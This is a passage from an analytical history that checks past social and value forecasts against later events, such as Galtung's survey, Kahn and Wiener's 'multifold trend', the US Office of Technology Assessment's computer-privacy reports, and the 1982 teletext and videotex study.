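There are good reasons to discount his verdict. He had directed the study, set no criteria in advance, and was writing at the midpoint of the forecast period, when Western Europe was in the worst of a long slump. Figures for 2000 show a more mixed result.

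The respondents correctly forecast that unemployment would rise in Britain, where the rate was about 2 per cent in 1967, above 11 per cent in 1984 and below 6 per cent in 2000. However, most of the increase Galtung saw in 1984 had gone by 2000. Poland officially had no unemployment in 1984 but a rate above 15 per cent in 2000, after the fall of communism, which Polish respondents presumably did not foresee. In much of Western Europe and Japan, unemployment was so low in 1967 that it had little room to fall.

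Crime figures also support the forecasts. The police in England and Wales recorded about 1.2 million offences in 1967 and more than 5 million in 2000. Some of that growth came from better reporting and new counting rules, however, and surveys of victims show crime falling after 1995. Crime was already rising in 1967, so extending the trend would have produced the same forecast.

Happiness doesn't fit the forecast. Comparable European surveys began only in 1973, but between then and 2000 the share of Britons satisfied with their lives stayed at around 85 per cent, and the Dutch figure stayed above 90. Nobody measured kindness. The nearest measure is trust in strangers, which fell sharply in Britain and rose in the Netherlands between 1981 and 1999.

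The respondents were right about two conditions of life, at least in the countries checked here, and wrong or untestable on the two items closest to how people feel and behave. The questionnaire did improve on Rescher's panel by covering religion, sexual freedom and the role of women, which have no entries of their own among the panel's 34 values. Opinion on these subjects moved a long way. In the United States the share who saw nothing wrong with sex before marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1972 to about 42 per cent in 2000, and the share willing to vote for a woman as president rose from just over half in 1969 to more than nine in ten in 1999.

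### The long trend

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose list of inventions Albright later scored, also forecast cultural change. Their essay appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus* devoted to the Commission on the Year 2000, and they expanded it into a book the same year. They described a "multifold trend" in the West that they traced back to the Middle Ages. Its first element was an increasingly "Sensate" culture, meaning one that was worldly, secular, pragmatic and pleasure-seeking. They took the word from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin. They expected the trend to continue and spread.

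The trend broadly continued. Churchgoing fell across Western Europe and sexual morality loosened. The change was less steady in the United States, where the share of people telling Gallup that religion was very important in their lives fell from 70 per cent in 1965 to 52 per cent in 1978, then rose to about 60 per cent in 2000. This is the best result of any value forecast from the period. But the forecast was that the trend would continue, so it cannot beat a baseline that assumes the same. It also gave no dates or amounts, and a reader in 1967 could not have learned from it whether American religion would recover after 1978.

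Kahn made a more specific forecast a few years later. According to Westinghouse, he predicted that the 1970s would be a "Counter-Reformation" against the counterculture, and cited the growth of fundamentalist religion as a sign of a return to traditional values. He was early and partly right. Religious conservatives became a national political force at the end of the decade, but attitudes to premarital sex grew more permissive throughout the 1970s.

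### Which forecasts named a technology?

Few of the forecasts in Baier and Rescher's book linked changes in values to technology, despite its subtitle, *The Impact of Technological Change on American Values*. The lists of rising and falling values are forecasts about American society as a whole and do not depend on Gordon's twenty developments.

The most specific link between a technology and values came from Rescher's panel, which thought that socially accepted personality-control drugs would lead people to put more emphasis on self-respect, self-reliance, privacy and freedom from interference. This is plausible, because people guard a thing more closely when somebody gains the ability to tamper with it. Antidepressants did become common in the 1990s, but no survey isolates their effect on self-reliance, so nobody can say whether the forecast came true.

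The panel predicted that many other technologies, including artificial organs, worldwide satellite communication, household robots, automated libraries and weather control, would have a very large impact on values. Westinghouse's summary lists no specific values or directions of change for this group, so these predictions fall short even of issue identification.

Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, explained in Daedalus how a technology could change values. If medicine slowed ageing, he argued, middle-aged people would worry less about dying of disease and more about staying young, and the culture would become more hedonistic. He was more cautious about computers. He expected tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices to be linked to central machines, but thought they would affect intellectual life and organisations more than daily routines.

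Forecasts about privacy suffered most from the lack of a link to technology. Bell expected less privacy and mentioned the loss together with "the pressures of density". Rescher thought the sheer number of people was eroding it. Hazard, another forecaster quoted by Westinghouse, predicted that urbanisation would downgrade it, and also suggested that television surveillance could help to keep order in the cities. Rescher's panel, asked about privacy in general, expected little change. These forecasts cannot all be right, since they have the same value falling with crowding, rising with drugs and changing little overall. Bell, Rescher and Hazard all tied privacy to crowding, and none of them connected the coming struggle over it to the computer terminals that Bell had just described. The same issue of Daedalus included an essay by the legal scholar Harry Kalven on the problems of privacy in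 the year 2000, so the idea was available.

### Toffler's missing profession

In his introduction to the Pittsburgh book, Toffler forecast an occupation of "value-impact forecasters", who would use scientific tools to show what moral choice was being made each time somebody funded a line of research or released an invention. He predicted that every large company and government agency would need them, and that they would soon work at the "hot center of decision-making".

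By the early 1980s businesses could choose among many forecasts of changing values. Burris's master's thesis at the University of Kansas, *Value Shifts and Management Training Needs Forecasts for 1990*, compared fourteen studies, including work by the research institute SRI International, the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White, and an association of life insurers. Such forecasting has continued. The *Annotated Bibliography on the Future of Values* (2013) describes one consulting firm's method of sorting people by the events and icons of their formative years.

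These forecasters worked on a different problem from Toffler's. Their clients wanted to know what employees and customers would want, so that managers could train staff and sell products. The forecasters treated values as something a firm must adapt to, and seldom asked how a particular invention would change them. Most of the studies Burris compared expected individualism and the desire for personal growth to increase by 1990, whereas Rescher's 1969 list had individualism declining. The turn toward individual fulfilment was already plain when the later studies were made, so it is hard to tell whether their forecasters had better methods or just a later starting point. In government, the nearest thing to Toffler's profession was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972.

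## What did the Office of Technology Assessment foresee about computers and privacy?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied particular technologies for the legislators who would fund or regulate them. Congress created it after a decade in which members complained about depending on others for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees judged scientific programmes on the testimony of the scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts.

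### From a committee's request to a report

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's basic function under its founding statute was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applied technology. The statute listed physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. It did not mention values, so the office's mandate covered changes in what people care about only as social or political effects.

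A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies. The director sat on the board without a vote. The board, the director in consultation with the board, or a committee chair could request a study. The chair could also do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member.

*Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five Office of Technology Assessment staff members, describes the rest of the procedure. A team of two to six analysts recruited an advisory panel from a broad range of interests, held workshops and hired contractors. Outside reviewers then read the draft in several rounds. The finished report usually contained an analysis of the problem and a set of options for Congress. A full study took about 24 months on average.

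The panel for the 1981 study of computer networks included the sociologists James Rule and Sherry Turkle, the network engineer Paul Baran, and the law professor Alan Westin, who had written a standard book on privacy. It also had members from the postal workers' union, a clothing retailer and a consumer group.

The office published about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on subjects from energy to biotechnology. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. That year a new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink government, ended the office's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, argued that other agencies did the same work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out.

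### The 1981 report: apprehension will grow

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981), an overview for three congressional committees, predicted that small computers would become common in homes and that most computers would be connected to a network at least part of the time by the end of the 1980s. Home computers took about a decade longer, but the forecast was broadly right.

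The privacy chapter is six pages long and contains the clearest forecast of attitudes in the office's main reports on computing. Recent polls had shown concern about privacy rising steadily, and some social scientists thought the public saw computers as a symbol of the growing power of large organisations. The office wrote that as the systems spread, "the public's apprehension is also expected to grow", along with pressure on officials to control or even stop some uses. This forecast gave a direction and could have proved wrong, but it matches what extending the trend in the polls would have given.

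The office came closer to the question of values in a separate chapter on information policy, where it wrote that the values Americans attach to privacy "may change" if larger systems gradually removed people's ability to hide their private activities. It did not say whether people would then value privacy more or less. It added that permanent storage could stop a criminal from starting over, which is an early version of the problem behind Europe's right to be forgotten.

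The office classed changes in social attitudes to privacy as a long-term effect, outside current policy problems, and said it had not tried to address such effects in detail. It wrote of the many factors involved, "Society has not as yet learned how to predict the consequences." It recommended research but reported that university groups studying the social effects of computers struggled to get funding.

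Most of the privacy chapter consists of issue identification. The table sets its main worries against later events.

| Worry in 1981 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies sharing personal data under a vague rule about "compatible" uses | Congress regulated computer matching in 1988 |
| Political mailing lists that amount to dossiers | In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users |
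| Shops recording purchases and selling the data | Data brokers became an industry; since 2020 Californians have had a right to stop such sales |
| Easy searching of public records, such as car licences | A stalker traced the actress Rebecca Schaeffer through vehicle records and killed her in 1989; Congress restricted access in 1994 |
| Privacy of electronic mail | Congress extended wiretap law to e-mail in 1986 |
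| Employers tracking staff electronically | A continuing dispute, with no general federal law |
| Pocket lie detectors used in secret | They never became common; Congress restricted employers' lie-detector tests in 1988 |
| A patchwork of contradictory privacy laws | Separate federal laws for video rentals, children's data, banks and health records, and about twenty general state laws by 2025 |
| The United States as "odd man out" on data crossing borders | The EU's Court of Justice struck down transatlantic data arrangements in 2015 and 2020 |

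Eight of the nine disputes the Office predicted became substantial conflicts. If each prediction had independently had an even chance of coming true, eight or more would have done so only about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the Office's skill, because several of the disputes had already begun by 1981 and one dispute can set off another. Still, a long list of vague fears would have had a much lower success rate.

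The office also correctly foresaw that privacy problems would come from computers collecting more and more information without people's knowledge or consent. Participants in the 1970s debate had assumed that people hand over information in exchange for a benefit, and that the record-keeper then owes them fair treatment. A few years before the office's assessment, a federal privacy commission had judged commercial mailing lists harmless. The office disagreed because the lists were starting to record people's religion and income and the causes they supported.

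### The 1986 report: a national database by default

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) dealt with the federal government's own files. In 1965 the Social Science Research Council had proposed a National Data Center to bring together statistics from all federal agencies, but after hearings, congressional committees remained unconvinced that it could keep records confidential. The Privacy Act of 1974 let people see and correct their federal records, and it generally barred agencies from using information for a new purpose without consent.

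When Congress passed the Act, agencies kept most of their record systems on paper. The office surveyed more than 140 parts of the government and asked agencies to list only their ten largest record systems under the Act. Those that answered reported 539 systems holding 3.5 billion records, and 60 per cent of the systems were at least partly computerised. The agencies surveyed had gone from a few thousand microcomputers in 1980 to over 100,000 in 1985, but only about 8 per cent of agencies had updated their privacy guidelines to cover them.

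Three techniques worried the authors most:

- In computer matching, an agency compares two files record by record to find people who appear in both, such as federal employees who have defaulted on student loans.
- In front-end verification, it checks an applicant's statements against other files before paying a benefit.
- In computer profiling, it searches a file for people who fit a chosen type.

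Each search had its own justification, usually detecting fraud. The office warned that together the searches were leading rapidly to "the creation of a de facto national database" covering most Americans, with records linked by social security number. If Congress did nothing, it would in effect be endorsing that database.

This has held up well as a forecast about administration. In 1996 Congress set up a national directory of newly hired workers to trace parents who owed child support. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share their unclassified records with one another. The order's title includes the aim of stopping "waste, fraud, and abuse", the same phrase the 1986 report uses to explain why agencies were matching files.

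The office's finding about values was much more cautious. It wrote that privacy "continues to be a significant and enduring value" for Americans, based on a review of opinion polls that it had commissioned. In Louis Harris's polls, the share of Americans "very concerned" about threats to their privacy rose from 25 per cent in January 1978 to 31 per cent that December and 48 per cent in 1983. The office also noticed that Congress and the executive branch had moved the other way since 1974, from privacy towards efficiency and saving money. It reported growing public support for government action but did not predict how far or how long this growth would continue.

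The office recognised that its evidence was weak. Most pollsters had asked about privacy in general, and hardly any had asked about matching or profiling. People also meant different things by an invasion of privacy, from government surveillance to gossiping neighbours. The office therefore knew much more about people's general concern for privacy than about how they would react to the techniques it was studying.

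### Critical Connections: the direction left open

By 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment was asking broader questions. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had requested a study of new communication technologies, and *Critical Connections* (1990) examined their effects on business, politics, culture and individuals, with a chapter on each. The 1981 team, by contrast, had covered social attitudes in a few paragraphs.

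In the foreword the director, John Gibbons, said that the technologies would create opportunities in some areas and "may constrain activities" in others. According to the summary, online systems might let citizens speak directly to officials and to each other, making them less dependent on established institutions. But new channels could also produce new gatekeepers, and people already in power had sometimes tried to limit access. Targeted messages would help citizens find others who shared their views and form new interest groups, but business use of them could overload people with information and make privacy harder to secure.

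The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw more connection and less privacy, and expected gains in one area of life to bring losses in another. It did not say which effect would prevail. It wrote that the outcome would depend on decisions government and business were then making, and that if Congress failed to act, technical change and entrenched interests would take away its chance to choose.

This is a reasonable way to advise a legislature, but nearly any later state of opinion would fit it. A reader in 1990 could learn from the passages on targeting that privacy was at stake, but not whether Americans would resist targeted messages or get used to them. Public opinion was tested within months, when the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax planned to sell a disc of names, addresses and estimated incomes for some 120 million Americans. About 30,000 people complained, and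 the companies withdrew it in January 1991. The office's 1981 forecast that people would press for an end to some uses of computers fits this episode better than anything in the 1990 summary.

### What happened to attitudes

Between December 1978 and 1983, the share of Americans who told Harris they were very concerned about their privacy rose by 17 points, or about 3.4 points a year. At that rate it would have reached almost 90 per cent by 1995, but Harris surveys in the first half of the 1990s still put it at about half. The 1981 forecast was therefore right for the first few years, after which concern stayed high but mostly stopped rising on this measure.

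A feeling of helplessness became more prominent later. In 2014 Pew Research Center found that 91 per cent of adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information. The following year Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found that 58 per cent of American internet users agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Turow's team called these people resigned.

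| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, December 1978 | Very concerned about threats to personal privacy | 31% |
| Harris, 1983 | The same | 48% (77% with "somewhat concerned") |
| Harris, early 1990s | The same | About half |
| Turow and colleagues, 2015 | Want control over marketers' data, and accept having little | 58% |
| Pew Research Center, 2019 | Concerned about how companies use their data | 79% |
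| Pew Research Center, 2023 | The same | 81% |
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | Doubt that anything they do to protect their privacy will make much difference | 61% |

The questions differ, so the table cannot measure any rise in resignation. It does show that people stayed worried while many doubted they could do anything about it. They also still wanted protection. In 2023, 72 per cent told Pew that there should be more government regulation of how companies use personal data. The value of privacy seems to have endured, as the office said in 1986, but what people expected to happen changed.

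Opinion on government surveillance was less steady. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought it necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to 55 per cent just after the attacks of September 2001, then fell to 40 per cent by 2011. This looks like a temporary reordering of values, like the one during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The newest survey, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), covered 3,488 US adults in June 2026. About half thought that AI would make patients' health information less secure, and large shares were unsure about its effects. In 1981 the office had listed medicine among the fields that urgently needed privacy rules. But the 2026 question measures how safe people think their records will be, and someone who cared little about privacy could also think AI would make them less secure.

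### The laws that did and did not pass

In 1981 the office predicted a long series of separate privacy bills rather than one omnibus law covering all personal data, public and private, of the kind European countries were adopting. Congress behaved much as the office had expected. The office explained that the executive branch and the privacy commission had rejected an omnibus law because it would have to fit both banks and corner shops and could require another regulator. Sweden's new data board had received 20,000 licence applications in its first year.

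The Office of Technology Assessment published a study of electronic surveillance in October 1985, a year before Congress extended wiretap law to e-mail. In the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, Congress required agencies to draw up written agreements before matching files and to weigh the costs against the benefits. The office's 1986 survey had shown the need for the cost-benefit requirement, since only three of 37 agencies said they had done a cost-benefit analysis before a match.

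Congress did not take up the most ambitious option in the 1986 report, an independent data protection board, and by the end of 2025 it had not passed a comprehensive privacy law. A House committee approved such a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and a successor stalled in 2024. Some states have passed their own privacy laws, beginning with California in 2018.

Many Americans told pollsters that they wanted more regulation, so the lack of a federal law is poor evidence that they did not care about privacy. But public opinion had always been less clear about how to protect it. In 1970s polls that the office reviewed, 62 per cent thought it very important to have an independent agency to handle privacy complaints, yet 46 per cent opposed a National Privacy Protection Agency. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how concerned people would be could therefore have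 been wrong about the laws.

### Scores and omissions

| Report | Issue identification | Directional forecast | Quantified forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Strong: eight of nine main worries became conflicts | One: growing apprehension, right at first, then concern levelled off | None |
| 1986 | Strong on data sharing between agencies | None: described past polls and called privacy enduring | None |
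| 1990, opening summary | Good: privacy, information overload, unequal access | Left open | None |

All three teams predicted what would come under pressure better than they predicted how people would respond. Errors about the technology do not explain this difference, because the 1981 and 1986 teams described networked records and targeted messages quite accurately.

The most important omission in the 1981 and 1986 reports is resignation. In 1981 the office expected apprehension to lead to political pressure and did not consider that people might stay apprehensive but give up. It came closest when it remarked that the value of privacy "may change" once nobody could hide anything. The 1986 report cited a 1983 Harris survey in which 84 per cent of Americans thought somebody could fairly easily compile a master file of their credit, medical and travel records, and 78 per cent said this would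 violate their privacy. The office presented both figures as evidence of public disapproval, but many of the same people evidently objected to something they already thought was easy to do. Turow's team would find a similar combination three decades later.

In its 1981 privacy chapter, OTA was concerned about records that organisations gathered without asking. It also did not foresee that people would willingly publish details of their own lives, or click "agree" on terms they had not read in order to use a free service. People still give formal consent, but in 2023 more than half of Americans told Pew that they often accepted privacy policies without reading them.

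The 1986 report covered only federal records, so its omission of advertising is not a fault. However, it did not foresee how much a security emergency could change public opinion. It treated law enforcement mainly as an interest that agencies pressed against the public's wish for privacy, but after September 2001 much of the public sided with the agencies for a time.

### Neutral experts and hidden choices

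The best-known critique of the office's method is Richard Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). According to the Congressional Research Service, Sclove, an advocate of citizen participation in technology policy, argued that the office sometimes helped create a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Choosing what to study and which effects count involves value judgements, which a neutral tone can hide. Sclove also found that the office identified ethical and social implications inconsistently, overlooked effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and had not learned to draw out the informed views of lay people.

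The computing reports support part of this criticism, since their treatment of social effects varies from a few paragraphs in 1981 to whole chapters in 1990. The charge about interactions fits less well, because the 1981 study examined what happens when computers and telecommunications combine. The office also did not hide every conflict of values. In 1981 it described the commercial, private and public value of information as three interests in tension and said it was Congress's job to balance them.

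The office left more basic choices unexamined. In 1986 it noted that privacy can mean solitude, intimacy, anonymity and much else, but it worked mainly with Westin's definition of privacy as people's claim to decide what others learn about them, because Congress had built the Privacy Act on it. That made sense for a report about the Act. But if privacy means control, the obvious remedy is to give people more rights to see and correct their records and to consent to how they are used, and the office's own findings showed that few people could use such rights effectively. Another definition, such as the expectation that information will stay in the setting where someone gave it, would have led to different questions for the public, and a panel of lay people might have raised them.

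Former staff reject the claim that the office left the public out, which one called "outrageous". Another, Fred Wood, who directed the 1986 project, said that participation by organised groups was a bedrock principle, but that it took time and could still be unbalanced. The 1986 study drew on the lay public's views mostly through opinion polls, in which people answer questions chosen by others.

The office's own staff had made some of the same criticisms 17 years before Sclove. For the 1993 review, a staff team read 18 of the office's reports and found lapses of objectivity in seven. In some cases the authors had not given their reasons for a controversial starting point. The team urged colleagues to be explicit about their value choices. It also found little or no analysis of the options in about eight of the reports, and learned that options usually came from brainstorming and from a project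 director "sitting and thinking".

The reviewers rated 13 reports that started from an existing problem more highly than five that started from a new technology. They acknowledged that with so few reports the difference may be chance, but suggested that today's problems may be easier for analysts to grasp than tomorrow's. The privacy reports fit this pattern. The 1986 team studied file-matching that agencies were already doing and gave a precise warning, while the 1990 team, which produced *Critical Connections*, had to consider a whole communications system still being developed and left more questions open. The reviewers nevertheless used *Critical Connections* as one of their examples of especially good policy analysis. They were judging how useful each report was to Congress and did not score its predictions.

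The office's defenders would say that this is the right test. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that members of Congress often want a trustworthy account of their options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, rather than to be told what to do. Peter Blair, a former manager at the office, has written that its founders designed its reports to inform debate without recommending particular actions. On this view, *Critical Connections* left the outcome open because it was for Congress to decide.

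The defence answers the complaint that the office gave no firm advice, but it is less convincing when applied to forecasts of public attitudes. Members of Congress weighing whether to regulate targeted advertising would want to know how people will feel about it, since Congress cannot choose that. Forecasting that concern will probably level off while people lose faith in their own control is not a recommendation. The statute called for "probable" impacts, which requires some judgement of likelihood, and the office made such a judgement in 1981 when it wrote that public apprehension would grow.

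## What did early studies of home information services get right about daily life?

The Office of Technology Assessment looked at computers mainly from the side of the agencies and companies that kept records. Other researchers asked what families would do with their own terminal at home. *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* (1982), by Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), was the most ambitious of these studies. The US National Science Foundation funded the study. IFTF is a California research organisation that Olaf Helmer, co-author of RAND's 1964 survey, helped to found in 1968.

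### Two technologies and an imagined home

Teletext is a one-way service. A broadcaster sends pages of text in a repeating loop on unused lines of the television signal, and a decoder captures the page whose number the viewer enters. Videotex is two-way. A terminal or adapted television set connects to a central computer by telephone line or cable, and the computer sends the page the user picks from a menu. Because the computer receives the user's choices, it can also take orders, transfer money or pass on messages. Library Technology Guides (1982), an archive of library news, reported more than 50 American experiments with the two technologies.

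According to IFTF's catalogue, the researchers issued a report on existing systems in May 1981 and background papers for a workshop on technical standards that June. In estimating the market, they counted any household with a television or telephone as a possible customer, and they thought the speed of adoption would depend mainly on whether advertisers would subsidise the service.

To describe daily life, they assumed that the systems had spread widely and wrote an account of an American home in 1998. They reasoned by analogy with television and the car, which had unplanned side effects on children, cities and hospital emergency rooms. The account was therefore a scenario based on a market forecast, and many of its social claims hold only if the terminals are widely adopted.

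Reinhold's *Technology Could Transform* (1982) covered the study for the New York Times, and *Retro* (2011), a blog post, reprints much of the article. The researchers imagined a home, which they called an "electronic cottage", where the family works, studies and takes part in community life together.

### Eight claims and what happened

The table compares eight of the study's claims with later events, using mostly American figures from the Census Bureau, other official sources and national surveys.

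| Claim in 1982 | Kind | By about 2000 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of households with two-way service by the end of the century | Behaviour | 41.5% had internet at home in August 2000 | About nine in ten |
| Much more work done at home | Behaviour | 3.3% worked mainly at home, up from 2.3% in 1980 | 5.7% in 2019, 17.9% in 2021, 13.8% in 2023 |
| Friendships formed by interest | Behaviour | In a 1995 survey, 14% of internet users had friends they knew only online | By 2015, 57% of teenagers had made a friend online |
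| Data about the household flowing out | Behaviour | About 85% of websites in a 1998 government sample collected personal details | Routine |
| Custom news, with no need for objectivity | Behaviour and value | Web portals offered personal news pages from 1996 | Personal feeds are common, but most people still want impartial news |
| Regular electronic referenda | Behaviour | None | None in the US; Estonians cast about half their votes for parliament online in 2023 |
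| The end of the two-party system | Behaviour | Two parties took 96% of the presidential vote, against 92% in 1980 | 98% in 2024 |
| The return of the extended family, with older people more welcome | Behaviour and attitude | Approval of shared homes had already risen by 1991 | 18% lived in multigenerational homes in 2021, up from 7% in 1971 |

The 40 per cent figure is a rare quantified forecast, and it came within two points. Some luck was involved, because only 26 per cent of households had the internet in December 1998, so a 40 per cent forecast for the year of the imagined home would have been 14 points too high. There is also some doubt about what the researchers forecast. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, a news story in Education Week, gives close to 40 per cent as their estimate for one-way teletext by the early 1990s. If that is what they meant,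 the forecast failed badly, because teletext never caught on in the United States.

The most instructive error was about home working. The researchers expected it to free programmers, analysts, planners and other information workers from the eight-to-five day. By 2000 two households in five had the necessary connection, yet the share of people working mainly at home had risen by only one percentage point in twenty years. That share jumped when the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, and much of the increase lasted.

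Slow connections explain part of the delay in home working, but managers also had to accept that staff they could not see were working. Surveys by Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that many Americans viewed home working more favourably after the pandemic forced people to try it. The obstacle was partly a social norm, but the 1982 study treated the change as a matter of equipment. People now value home working in Rescher's sense, because they would give something up for it. Aksoy and colleagues (2022) surveyed workers in 27 countries and found that, on average, they valued the option of working from home two or three days a week at about 5 per cent of their pay.

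The researchers expected people to find friends and allies electronically, through shared interests and skills rather than age and social class. They were right that people would meet online. By 2017 about 39 per cent of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met that way, according to the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and his colleagues. But social class still shapes friendship. A 2022 study of some 70 million American Facebook users by the economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that people's friends still tended to have incomes like their own.

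Pew found that the share of Americans who thought online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44 per cent in 2005 to 59 per cent in 2013. The 1982 researchers had forecast online dating but had not considered whether people would think it respectable.

### The few claims about values

Six of the eight claims concern only what people or firms would do. The other two also concern what people would think, but neither gives much evidence of forecasting skill.

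Tydeman and colleagues wrote that once a service could tailor news to each household, nobody would need to cover a range of subjects or be objective. This was a perceptive forecast of the supply of news, but if they meant that people would stop caring about objectivity, they were wrong. In a 2017 Pew survey of 38 countries, a median of 75 per cent of people said it was never acceptable for a news organisation to favour one political party. Many people hold that view and still choose partisan news, so a forecaster who judged their values by their news choices would have been wrong.

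The researchers were more cautious about the extended family. They thought it might return if old people could earn money through electronic work at home, which would make them "more desirable to have around". More generations do now share homes, and the sociologist Duane Alwin found that Americans became more favourable between 1973 and 1991 to older people living with their grown children. But that shift came before most homes had any network connection, and people who live in such households today mainly cite money and the need for care. The researchers were right about the direction of change but wrong about its cause, which matters to a government that wants to know what a technology will do.

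The researchers suggested that networks of voters might draw up their own slates of candidates and end the American two-party system. Instead, the two parties' share of the vote rose, although the share of Americans who call themselves independents also grew, to more than four in ten in Gallup's polls. Voters became less attached to the parties but had little reason to leave them, because only the largest party wins a seat. Forecasts of behaviour based on attitudes need to take such rules into account.

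### Wrong about the device, right about the use

Videotex failed in the United States. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed its Viewtron service in 1986 after losing about $50 million. The internet then took over most of the uses Tydeman and colleagues had described: messages, shopping, banking, news and looking things up.

A study can predict how people will use a technology without predicting which device they will use. People already wrote letters, compared prices and read newspapers, and any machine that made these cheaper or quicker was likely to attract them. Which machine would win depended on prices, standards and business decisions that were much harder to foresee. The study's predictions about use therefore required only that some cheap two-way link reach the home, and they could hold even if its stronger assumption about videotex failed.

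A narrow definition of videotex could lead people at the time to overlook the services closest to what came next. Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex* (1984) reported a talk on the American market by Albert Tedesco, a television executive, who refused to count CompuServe and The Source as videotex because they lacked good graphics. Home computer users were already exchanging messages on these services.

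Getting the device wrong did limit what the study anticipated, however. In a videotex system, a limited number of companies supply the pages and households choose among them, whereas anyone can publish on the web. Tydeman and colleagues expected individuals to compile their own newspapers and consumer guides, but mostly for their own use, so their scenario included little about what ordinary people would reveal, or do to one another, in public.

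Some contemporaries saw more of this by thinking through a single application. In *Four Essays on Telematics and Videotex*, Sebestyen and Maurer (1983) described games in which strangers would walk through a maze under cover names, swap hints, arrange to meet there again and perhaps reveal who they were. They noted that the telephone had never been much use for making acquaintances, and expected such games to bring people together, whereas watching television isolated them. Pew's 2015 survey found that 36 per cent of the teenagers who had made a friend online had done so while playing a game. Sebestyen and Maurer's forecast carries more weight than a general statement about new peer groups because it explained how these friendships would form.

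### Counting the misses

The 1982 study owes much of its present reputation to Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* (2014). Its writer was impressed by how much Tydeman and colleagues had got right despite backing the wrong technology, and listed seven projections that would sound familiar and three that had missed or were not yet common. Getting seven out of ten right would be an excellent result for social forecasts.

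The score is lower if the deadline counts. The study described 1998, so 2000 is a generous date for judging it. By then, of Pew's seven successes, only the flow of personal data out of the home was plainly a reality. Four had partly come true:

- Personal news pages existed but few people relied on them.
- Some internet users had made friends online.
- Mergers had created national banks, but home banking had not reduced the number of branches, which grew until about 2009.
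- Music on demand had arrived through Napster, a file-sharing service that courts soon shut down.

Neither of the remaining two predictions, work at home and a new profession of information brokers, had come true on any significant scale. If each partial success counts as half a point, the study scores three out of ten.

The study would do better if judged in 2026 than it did in 2014. More people work from home, and shops now send paper towels on a regular schedule, which Pew had counted as a miss. The Japanese evaluators also found that, if they ignored the predicted dates, more topics had fully come true the longer they waited. But a government that had prepared in 1982 for a surge in home working before 1998 would have expected it more than twenty years too early.

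Pew also chose which projections to list, and left out the extended family and the expectation that schooling would move into the home, which Walton reported. About 1.7 per cent of American children were home-schooled in 1999 and about 3 per cent twenty years later. The researchers also expected home shoppers to control manufacturing by ordering exactly what they needed, but most factories still make goods before anyone orders them. This doesn't make the study a bad one, but its good score depends on reading it with the internet in mind and picking the passages that fit.

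### Two studies from 1971

In 1971 Paul Baran, a founder of the Institute for the Future (IFTF), wrote a handbook of forecasts for the institute under a grant from the US Defense Department's research agency. Baran was an engineer who had done much of the early work on packet switching, the method by which the internet moves data, and he sat on the Office of Technology Assessment's network panel in 1981. IFTF's *Forecasting the Internet*, a tribute after his death, credits him with foreseeing online shopping, news and banking. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) reproduces some of his descriptions, including a "dedicated newspaper" whose contents the reader has chosen in advance and a restaurant service that shows menus, prices and pictures of the dishes and takes reservations.

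Baran also tried to measure demand through a 1970 questionnaire survey covering thirty likely services, reported in *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (Baran, 1975). He estimated that the industry would essentially start in 1980 and build up to $20 billion a year. The starting date was very close, since CompuServe and The Source opened to home users in 1979. The revenue estimate was far too high. His original report covered the years to 1990, when American online services for consumers still earned well under $1 billion a year.

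Baran's thirty services are all things a household might buy. A commenter on Boing Boing's post noticed that the user is always a consumer of information, and that nobody in 1971 seems to have imagined children making videos for the whole world to see. Baran's descriptions also include no forecast of what people would come to value, which shows that a forecast can be accurate about uses without addressing values.

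The other study did give values a place. In 1970 the White House's Office of Science and Technology hired the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit engineering firm, to work out a general method for technology assessment. MITRE tested it on several technologies and paid for a pilot on computer networks itself. O'Neill (1971), in *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, describes seven steps:

1. Define the task.
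2. Describe the technology.
3. State assumptions about society.
4. Identify the areas it will affect.
5. Make a first analysis of the effects.
6. List possible actions.
7. Revise and complete the analysis.

Values, goals and priorities appear in the third step as conditions that can speed up or slow down a technology, and in the fourth as things the technology may change. O'Neill warned that the eventual balance between these influences would not always be obvious. This model of value change is better than the one Rescher's panel had because it also allows people's reactions to alter the technology.

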